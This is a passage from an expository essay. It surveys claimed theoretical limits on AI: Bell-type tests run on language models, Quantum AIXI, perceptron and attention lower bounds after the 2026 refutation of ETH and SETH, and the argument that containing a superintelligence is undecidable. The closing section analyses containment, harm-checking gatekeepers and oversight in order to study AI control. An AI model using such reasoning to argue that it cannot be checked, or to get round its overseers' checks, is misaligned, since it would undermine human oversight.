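A language model usually has direct access to its instructions because they are part of its input, and it can use them throughout its answer. Even a system with an auxiliary variable only has to store a small amount of extra information. The bound could help a designer decide how much storage to provide for it, but it doesn't rule out any task.

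It also has little to do with quantum physics. Consider a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees by day but not by night. If day and night are equally likely, I(C; O | S) at that temperature is one bit, and a two-position switch is enough to meet the requirement. Kim says that a positive value is not in itself a test of Kochen–Specker contextuality. A positive value also doesn't establish contextuality in Robert Spekkens's broader sense, which concerns whether a model can give the same underlying description to experimental procedures that are statistically indistinguishable. *Warring Contextualities* (Bozzetto and Hance, 2026) compares the two senses.

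A companion paper has the same limitation. Kim (2026), in *Contextuality as an External Bookkeeping Cost under Fixed Shared-State Semantics*, defines a cost as the least information about the context that an external label must carry, and proves a lower bound on it. In that model, the cost is zero only if the context does not affect the output, so it is positive for the thermostat too. Kim says the result covers one simple kind of simulation and is not a no-go theorem for every classical architecture.

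### Bell tests on language models

Other researchers have run versions of the CHSH test on language models and reported values above 2. The models ran as ordinary computer programs, so these values can't be evidence of anything that classical machines can't do. The disagreement is over what the values imply about language and thought.

In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) had two agents, Alice and Bob, interpret sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow". Each agent ran on a model picked at random from several companies' products and received a short description of a person, with an age and a home town. Each interpreted the sentence under two different prompts, for example as a surgeon and as a bus driver. Another model call sorted each interpretation into one of two prepared meanings, scored as +1 and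 −1. The group compared Alice's interpretations with Bob's for each of the four pairs of prompts and combined the averages as in the CHSH inequality.

The eight runs gave these values:

| Trials in the run | CHSH value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.33 |
| 200 | 1.83 |

Agostino and colleagues conclude that interpreting ambiguous language can be contextual in a non-classical way, and that a text has no definite meaning until someone interprets it. Their results support this only weakly. Four of the eight values are above 2, but the run with the most trials gave a value below 2, and the average across all runs, weighted by number of trials, is about 1.98. The two runs of five trials gave 2.8 and 1.2, which suggests that chance has a large effect in samples of that size.

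The calculation raises a further doubt, because a value of 2.8 implies that the four comparisons did not all use the same interpretations. If they had used the same four interpretations from each trial, the result could not have exceeded 2, by the same arithmetic that limits predetermined results. When the comparisons use different interpretations, a small sample can exceed 2 by luck even if neither agent influences the other.

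Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026) report a larger violation in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*. They asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for a good example of "The Animal Acts", where the act is making a sound. Each question offered one pair of animals, either horse and bear or tiger and cat, and one pair of sounds, either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. The model chose an animal and a sound together by picking one of the four resulting sentences, such as "The Tiger Growls". Horse, tiger, growls and snorts counted as +1, and the alternatives as −1.

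The group had earlier asked 81 people the same questions. For comparison, it collected 81 rounds of answers from each model with a prompt that encouraged imagination, and again with a neutral prompt. In a separate conversation, it guided each model through the questions step by step.

| Respondent | Conditions | CHSH value |
|---|---|---|
| 81 people | Questionnaire | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT | Prompt encouraging imagination | 2.25 |
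| ChatGPT | Neutral prompt | 3.09 |
| Gemini | Prompt encouraging imagination | 2.12 |
| Gemini | Neutral prompt | 4 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Guided conversation | 4 |

Reaching the highest possible value, 4, requires only knowing what noises animals make. Tigers growl, cats meow and horses snort, and each of those answers contributes +1. For horse or bear with growls or whinnies, the sensible answers are "The Horse Whinnies" and "The Bear Growls". Both count as −1, and the formula subtracts that term, so the total is 4. Separate measurements on entangled particles cannot give a value above 2.83, so a physical Bell test could not produce 3.09 or 4.

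In such a test, Alice's percentages stay the same whichever measurement Bob chooses. Here nothing prevents the choice of sound from affecting the choice of animal, and it did. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 62% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 15% of the time when they were snorts and meows. With the neutral prompt, the figures were 78% and 4%. People behaved similarly, at 86% and 23%. The experiment therefore didn't enforce local causality, so a value above 2 doesn't refute it.

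Aerts and colleagues answer that the absence of signals matters for showing nonlocality in space, whereas they are studying how meaning is organised. They use "entanglement" to mean that words behave differently in combination than in isolation. They also rely on Itamar Pitowsky's theorem that a violation rules out any single set of classical probabilities covering all the choices at once. They take the similar results for people and models as evidence that human and artificial cognition have converged on the same non-classical structure.

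Pitowsky's theorem is correct, but the tiger percentages already rule out such a single set, since one fixed probability of choosing the tiger cannot be both 62% and 15%. A program could reproduce all of ChatGPT's percentages by checking which animals and sounds are on offer and drawing a sentence from a list of ordinary probabilities for that question. The similarity between people and models may still be interesting as psychology, and a simple possible explanation is that the models learned from text that people wrote.

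Agostino and colleagues warn that the same kind of direct influence, which is common in psychological experiments, could explain the excess over 2 in their own experiment.

### What the Quantum AIXI result restricts

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison. In *Quantum AIXI*, Perrier (2025) constructs a version that exchanges quantum information with its surroundings and derives a limit on it from the Kochen–Specker theorem.

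Suppose the environment includes a set of measurements that has no Kochen–Specker colouring. Then no program, even on a quantum computer, can list in advance a definite result for every measurement the agent might make, if each result must be the same whatever else the agent measures with it. Such a list would be a colouring of the set, and no such colouring exists.

The restriction applies equally to a human physicist. It rules out one way of predicting, but an agent with any architecture can instead choose a measurement and then calculate the probability of each result, as physicists do. Perrier concludes that the agent's predictions must take its planned measurements into account, and that this complicates any proof that its beliefs approach the truth. Whether they do is still an open question in the model. The limit disappears if the environment contains no uncolourable set, and a program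 that plays chess or answers letters does not need to predict measurements on one.

Entanglement can still make prediction require far more computation. One of Perrier's examples is an environment that sends photons through a network of mirrors and beam splitters and reports where they come out. If some widely held conjectures about computation are true, no classical agent could approximate the best strategy there in a reasonable time. If the environment is only weakly entangled, a classical agent can come close to the quantum one with a polynomial amount of computation. With unlimited time, even the original AIXI could predict the photons, because ordinary computers can calculate quantum probabilities, however slowly. Perrier describes Quantum AIXI as impractical, partly because protecting it from errors would require millions of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

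### Whether anyone takes these theorems as a reason to stop

Cuffaro, Kim, Perrier, Agostino and colleagues, and Aerts and colleagues do not argue that Bell's theorem or the Kochen–Specker theorem is a reason to halt AI research. Agostino and colleagues come closest. They urge researchers to prioritize alternatives to today's language models and doubt that such models alone can ever amount to "strong" AI, but they base this on an argument about complexity that doesn't depend on their Bell test.

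The argument is that a reader must interpret each concept in a text, and each relation between two concepts, to recover exactly what the writer meant. The number of choices therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. If every choice carries some chance of error, the probability of getting them all right falls exponentially with the number of choices. This was offered in 2025 as an explanation for an apparent plateau in the performance of language models, which later models have surpassed.

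The calculation treats the choices as independent guesses, but in real text, settling one choice usually helps settle the next. A reader who takes "trunk" to be part of a car is unlikely to take "boot" in the same sentence for footwear. The calculation also counts any imperfect interpretation as a failure, when most purposes need only an adequate one and an unsure reader can ask. Agostino and colleagues say that the limit holds for any system that interprets language. That includes people, who work together successfully without recovering every nuance of what others mean.

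## Two limits on neural network designs: perceptrons and attention

Computer scientists have also proved limits on particular neural networks without borrowing from physics. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple networks called perceptrons cannot perform certain tasks. Many people later blamed their book for a long pause in neural network research. Since 2022, other researchers have proved that attention, the central operation of today's language models, requires a lot of computation if an unproved hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026.

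### Exclusive-or and the single threshold unit

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that could learn to classify pictures. It classifies a picture with a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights after every mistake. If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule finds such a set after finitely many corrections.

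For some tasks no such weights exist. The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To compute it, a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

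Two layers are enough to compute XOR. In the first layer, one unit outputs h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1. Another outputs h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. The final unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5. This difference is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The machines in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) are more powerful than a single threshold unit. Each machine has many small detectors that take input from parts of a grid of black and white points, and each detector can compute any function of its points. One threshold unit then weighs the detectors' outputs. The theorems concern how much of the grid individual detectors need as input.

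One task is parity, deciding whether the number of black points is odd. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that for a grid of n points, at least one detector must take input from all n. Shuffling the points doesn't change the parity, so the weighted total can be averaged over every shuffle and will still fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on m, the number of black points. If no detector takes input from more than k points, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n.

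Another task, connectedness, is to decide whether the black points form a single piece. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one detector must cover a number of points that grows without limit as the grid grows. They also proved that detectors confined to small regions fail, however many there are. A simple version of the argument uses three long horizontal lines with one vertical link at each end. Each link joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. The figure is connected if the links join different pairs; otherwise, one line is left on its own.

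No detector sees both ends, so the total is the sum of one part that depends only on the left link and another that depends only on the right. The totals for the two connected figures add up to the same number as the totals for the two disconnected ones, because each pair contains each version of each link once. But to recognize connectedness, the perceptron would need both connected figures to exceed the threshold and neither disconnected one to do so, which would make the sums unequal. The perceptron fails to compute exclusive-or for the same reason.

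These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and detectors that receive input from only part of the picture. Minsky and Papert had only an opinion about networks with more layers, an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute logical functions such as exclusive-or. The way around the theorems was therefore known before the proofs, unlike the way around the Coleman–Mandula theorem, but nobody had a good method of training the extra layers.

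### Whether the book halted research

In the popular account, *Perceptrons* ended work on neural networks until the 1980s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined this account in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), interviewing many of the people involved. He argues that AI researchers came to treat results about single-layer machines as if they applied to neural networks in general, and that this helped to establish the rival approach, symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and representations.

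Olazaran also found that the main American groups were already struggling before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to find a way to train several layers and had turned to adaptive filters for telecommunications. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved towards robotics and symbolic methods. Minsky and Papert's arguments may still have contributed to these difficulties, because they circulated for several years before the book was published. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* in 1988 that part of their motive had been to stop money and effort from going into misguided applications of such networks.

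Funding changed for other reasons too. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had supported large symbolic AI laboratories, including Minsky's, since the early 1960s. In 1969 Congress required military-funded research to have a direct military purpose. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's best-known advocate, died in 1971. Work on neural networks continued on a smaller scale, including by Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

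The book probably sped up a decline that had already begun and made it harder to reverse. But its theorems gave no reason to abandon multilayer networks. Anyone who did so because of the book was relying on its authors' opinion or on a second-hand version of the proofs.

Backpropagation, a method of training multilayer networks, made them popular again. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no information about which changes would help. Backpropagation instead uses units whose output rises smoothly, so the network's error varies smoothly with every weight. The program works back from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the effect of each weight on the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

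Paul Werbos described backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and their examples included networks that learned exclusive-or and parity. In a new edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert replied that success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. Their objection had merit, because backpropagation has no general guarantee like the one for Rosenblatt's rule and can settle on poor weights. Researchers accepted the lack of a guarantee, and in practice backpropagation worked on far larger networks than anyone could build in 1988, including today's language models.

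### Why attention takes quadratic time

Most current language models are transformers, and their central operation is attention. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes three vectors, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The output for token *i* is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens *j*:

Σⱼ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ) **v**ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ).

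Tokens whose keys match the query closely get the most weight. Computing the formula directly takes one dot product for every pair of tokens, so the time grows with the square of the length of the text. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. A model that compares each token only with earlier ones needs about half as many dot products, but the growth is still quadratic.

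A formula with n² terms doesn't always take n² steps to compute. Multiplying every number in one list of n numbers by every number in another and adding the results involves n² products, but multiplying the two lists' totals gives the same answer. A similar shortcut would work for attention if the weight were **q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ. A program could combine all the keys and values once and reuse the result for every query. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, extend the shortcut to any polynomial in the dot product. The time then grows linearly with the length of the text, but exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. Real attention uses the exponential function, which is not a polynomial, so the question is whether a cleverer shortcut exists for it.

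### Lower bounds that depend on a hypothesis

All known quadratic lower bounds on the time attention needs are conditional, meaning they rely on an unproved hypothesis in addition to the usual premises of a no-go theorem. They are also milder than the perceptron theorems, since quadratic time makes long texts slow to process but not impossible.

The hypothesis is usually about satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. In k-SAT, no clause mentions more than k variables. Trying every assignment of m variables takes about 2ᵐ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that even 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εm) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The Strong Exponential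 Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε above zero, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)m) steps.

A problem called orthogonal vectors connects SAT to attention. Given two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some string from the first list and some string from the second never have a 1 in the same place. If each string records the days on which someone is busy, this means checking whether there are two people, one from each list, who are never busy on the same day. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in substantially fewer steps, such as n^1.99, even when the length of the strings is only a constant multiple of log n.

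In 2005 Ryan Williams proved that SETH implies this conjecture. His proof splits the m variables of a SAT problem into two halves and lists all 2^(m/2) assignments of each half. Each half-assignment becomes a string with one place per clause, with a 0 if it satisfies the clause and a 1 if it doesn't. If a string from one half and a string from the other never have a 1 in the same place, their combined assignment satisfies every clause. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in n^(2−ε) steps could therefore, with n = 2^(m/2), solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)m) steps, which would contradict SETH.

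Keles and colleagues continue the chain from orthogonal vectors to attention. They recode the strings so that the dot product of two strings counts the places where they don't clash. A pair of strings of original length d then scores d if it never clashes and at most d − 1 otherwise. They use one list as queries and the other, multiplied by a number C, as keys, and for each query they add up the exponentials of its scaled scores. If no pair is clash-free, every sum is at most n × e^(C(d−1)), but if such a pair exists, some sum is at least e^(Cd). With C = 2 ln n, the second bound is n times the first, so checking the n sums solves the problem.

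Standard attention also divides by the sum of the weights, and the proof needs a larger C to cover this step. Keles and colleagues show that the bound holds even if every output may be wrong by a fixed percentage. The bound assumes that the length of the vectors grows faster than log n and that the algorithm must handle every possible input. They leave open whether typical inputs are easier and whether a randomised algorithm could be faster.

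Josh Alman and Zhao Song found in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that how fast attention can be computed depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. According to the summary in Huang and Chen's *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), for vectors whose length is proportional to log n, attention takes nearly linear time if these numbers are well below √(log n). Once they reach that size, a fast and accurate algorithm would contradict SETH. Small numbers keep the exponentials within a range where a low-degree polynomial approximates them well, so the shortcut for polynomials works.

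These bounds apply to algorithms for attention, so a designer could avoid them by replacing attention with something else. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Hantao Yu, 2024) considers tasks such as finding the most or least similar pair in a large set of documents. A transformer can do this, but under a hardness hypothesis of the same kind, no algorithm, including any alternative architecture, can do it on every input in much less than quadratic time.

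### What designers did meanwhile

Researchers kept looking for designs that need less computation despite the lower bounds, and most had already given up computing attention exactly. Longformer and Big Bird compare each token with only some of the others, Reformer uses hashing to find tokens that are likely to match, and Performer replaces the exponential weights with a random approximation. Keles and colleagues objected that very few of these proposals came with a proven limit on the error.

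Other researchers kept exact attention and made it more efficient in practice. FlashAttention still compares every pair of tokens but moves much less data in and out of the processor's memory. Mamba, published in 2023, drops attention and carries a summary of fixed size from token to token, and Jamba (2024) alternates Mamba layers with attention layers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that uses a small computation to score every earlier token, then applies full attention only to the best matches. The scoring is still quadratic, but each comparison takes so little computation that long texts require much less overall.

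All of this is compatible with the theorems. Most users don't need an exact answer on the worst possible input, and a smaller constant in front of n² can help them more than a smaller exponent.

### The refutation of ETH and SETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic published its own refutation at almost the same time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms, for n variables and any fixed k, as

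2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so for every ε > 0 the time falls below 2^(εn) once n is large enough. That refutes ETH, and because it holds for every fixed k, it refutes SETH too. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

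The algorithms have no immediate practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. SETH concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can be false even though nobody can solve a real SAT problem any faster.

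The attention bounds therefore lose the support of SETH, but the refutation does not provide a fast algorithm for attention. The proofs convert a fast attention algorithm into a fast SAT algorithm, and nobody knows how to do the reverse.

### Whether the attention bounds can rest on orthogonal vectors

The bounds follow from SETH through the orthogonal vectors conjecture, so they can hold without SETH if that conjecture is true. Keles and colleagues' proof explicitly uses this intermediate step. Huang and Chen confirm that Alman and Song's proof does too, and that the refutation of SETH therefore does not affect it. The same applies to the lower bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025).

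Any method that solves Alman and Yu's task of finding the least similar documents can also solve orthogonal vectors. If each document is represented by a string that records which words it contains, two documents have no similarity exactly when no word is marked in both strings. Approximate versions need a longer argument. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), which appeared a month before the refutation, derives its bounds from the difficulty of finding an approximately closest pair of points, which Aviad Rubinstein had proved under SETH in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2018). Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2019) that a problem of this type is as hard as orthogonal vectors, so these bounds probably hold under the weaker conjecture too.

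That conjecture is still open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new SAT algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors. For strings of length c log n, the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, which approaches n² as c grows. Chukhin also proves, without unproven assumptions, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to solve the problem when the strings are somewhat longer. This proof is evidence for the conjecture, but it covers only a restricted kind of machine, and ordinary programs can do things that such circuits cannot.

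The recent record of similar conjectures is a reason for caution:

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| SETH | k-SAT takes close to 2ⁿ steps for large k | False |
| 3SUM | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False |
| Hyperclique | Finding k points that are fully linked, when each link joins three or more points, takes about nᵏ steps | False |
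| k-AP | Finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N takes about N² steps | False |
| Orthogonal vectors | Finding a pair without a clash takes about n² steps | Open |
| SAT with clauses of any length | No algorithm improves substantially on 2ⁿ | Open |

In early October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. Later that month, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) derived many of the lower bounds that had depended on the 3SUM hypothesis from the k-AP hypothesis instead. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted the k-AP hypothesis too, using an algorithm that AI models had found with very little human input. Those lower bounds therefore lost their new support as well.

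Some replacements for SETH are also too weak to support the limit on attention. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for n variables. This hypothesis preserves many older lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents. But an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.99 steps for N vectors would only give a SAT algorithm that takes about 2^(0.995n) steps, which the 1990 hypothesis allows.

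The hypothesis about clauses of any length is more useful because it still implies that orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time if the strings may be much longer than log n. This follows from Williams's construction, which turns each clause into one position in a string. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes another SAT hypothesis that would again imply that orthogonal vectors is hard.

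Fischer describes hardness hypotheses as markers of the "current frontier of our algorithmic knowledge". He argues that if speeding up a task would require refuting a hypothesis, researchers should start by trying to refute it. On this view, a conditional lower bound redirects research instead of ending it. A designer who wants exact attention in less than quadratic time on every input would therefore do best to work on the orthogonal vectors problem. A breakthrough there is possible, but it would have to overcome an obstacle shared by many other problems.

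Designers can also drop the premise that the vectors get longer as the text does. Huang and Chen give an algorithm for vectors of any fixed length d that takes about n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. For d = 2 or 3 this is nearly linear, and for d = 4 or 5 the exponent is 4/3. Many transformers use vectors of 64 numbers in each attention unit, which makes the exponent about 1.94. On a text of a million tokens, that would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 2.3, not counting the algorithm's overhead. The overhead grows with d and would almost certainly cancel the gain.

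## The proof that containing a superintelligence is undecidable

The lower bounds on attention depend on unproved hypotheses, and several related hypotheses turned out to be false in 2026. Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem is more secure, because it depends only on the widely accepted premise that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can carry out any algorithm.

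Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use Turing's result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest people. They circulated a first version in 2016, but the press covered the argument only after a journal published it in January 2021. The central theorem is correct, but people disagree about what it implies for a system that someone might actually build.

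### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but Turing proved that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

Suppose a program Halts(T, I) always determines correctly whether program T halts on input I. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program T and computes Halts(T, T), the result for T running on its own text. If the result is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if Halts returns yes and stops if Halts returns no. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

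Half of the problem is solvable, because anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it stop. But a program that has been running for a year may stop tomorrow, so watching it never proves that it will run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because it could be applied to a program that runs T on I, ignores the result and then outputs 7. That program outputs 7 exactly when T halts on I. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on which output the program gives for each input. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more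 than 100 instructions.

### The Harm function and the HaltHarm program

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine takes two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns TRUE, and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

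Harm must always finish and must make its prediction in isolation, because a test that hurt people would defeat its purpose. The proof is about Harm because Control depends on it.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps. It runs the Turing machine T on the input I, and then it runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time. The argument goes as follows:

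1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm(T, I) therefore harms people only if it reaches HarmHumans(), which happens exactly when T halts on I.
3. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE if T halts on I, and FALSE if it doesn't.
4. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so no such Harm exists.

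To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on any input. They say R must be able to do this because the program and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that D includes every input such a machine could take, and that R's language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

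### Every program and a particular program

According to the theorem, for every checker there is a program that the checker fails on. But no single program makes every checker fail, because for any given program and input, either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "safe" is right. Neither checker is useful, but they show that undecidability applies only to an unlimited class of questions. For a single program, the important question is whether someone can prove that it is safe. Even *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which argues more broadly that people cannot control advanced AI, notes that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

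Proving that a particular program is safe can be very easy. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. Neither instruction does anything forbidden, and the program stops after the second. There are infinitely many of these programs, one for each number, and a checker can recognise them all by their form. A program can also be provably safe when nobody knows whether it halts. If harm requires a particular instruction, and the program neither contains that instruction nor can change its own code, it will never do harm however long it runs.

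Other short programs are much harder to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still open, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. A programmer who wanted a safe version would leave out the forbidden act.

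Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to suggest that a superintelligence must be extremely hard to check. A busy beaver is a halting Turing machine that leaves at least as many symbols on its tape as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm recognises busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 mathematicians had not settled the question even for five states. A superintelligence would have vastly more states. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a large program designed to be easy to check may take less effort than a tiny machine that mathematicians study because it is hard.

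### Whether a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs

The added assumption is meant to extend the theorem about all programs to one particular machine. It succeeds if R runs any program it finds in its input, including any instruction to harm people. The input could then contain HaltHarm with any T and I, so no algorithm could predict for every input whether R would do harm.

However, the assumption requires only that R be *able* to simulate any program. A machine could simulate each program in isolation and then erase the result. It would be universal but harmless, for the same reason that running T is harmless in step 2 of the proof. Harm becomes undecidable only if the result of an arbitrary computation also determines whether the machine harms someone.

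*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, makes a similar point. It argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a useful system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that although a person could in principle carry out any program, we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

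CSER worried that readers would take the proof as a reason to move resources away from AI safety and formal verification (using mathematical proof to establish what a program does). In its reply, CSER compared the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also conceded that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

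Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but rejected it because, they say, it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a Turing-complete programming language (one that can express any computation), all of which they think it would need to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

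None of these features prevents a proof about a particular program. Most ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and people often write simple programs in them. Rich input need not be an obstacle either. Suppose a traffic-light controller uses a neural network to analyse video of a junction, but a few lines of separate code prevent the lights for two crossing roads from being green together. An engineer can prove that those lines work without understanding the network. This method requires an exact description of the dangerous outputs, which is much harder to produce for a system that gives advice or writes software.

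### Gatekeepers that may refuse safe programs

Control has to let R run if and only if R is harmless. Someone who cares mainly about safety can drop the requirement to run every harmless program, and run only those that come with a valid proof of safety. This method never admits an unsafe program, but it rejects some harmless ones. In Dardashti's terms, it gives up part of the goal. Pérez-Acle points out that eBPF, a widely used verifier for extensions to an operating-system kernel, already works this way.

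Pérez-Acle also proves that every such gatekeeper rejects some safe program whose code is about as long as the gatekeeper's own. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A reliable gatekeeper cannot accept any such certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. Refusing this program does no harm. The theorem doesn't determine how many useful programs a gatekeeper would have to refuse, and for advanced AI those refusals could be a serious loss.

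Alfonseca and colleagues concede that computer scientists make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They write that even the best case would leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't have to leave a risk of harm, because all the errors could be refusals of harmless machines. They also note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because learning makes its behaviour harder to foresee.

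Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* accepts the proof as showing that complete containment is impossible. The paper concludes that researchers should give up on absolute control and put their resources into managing risk, for example through monitoring and human oversight. It doesn't treat the proof as a reason to stop all work on containment.

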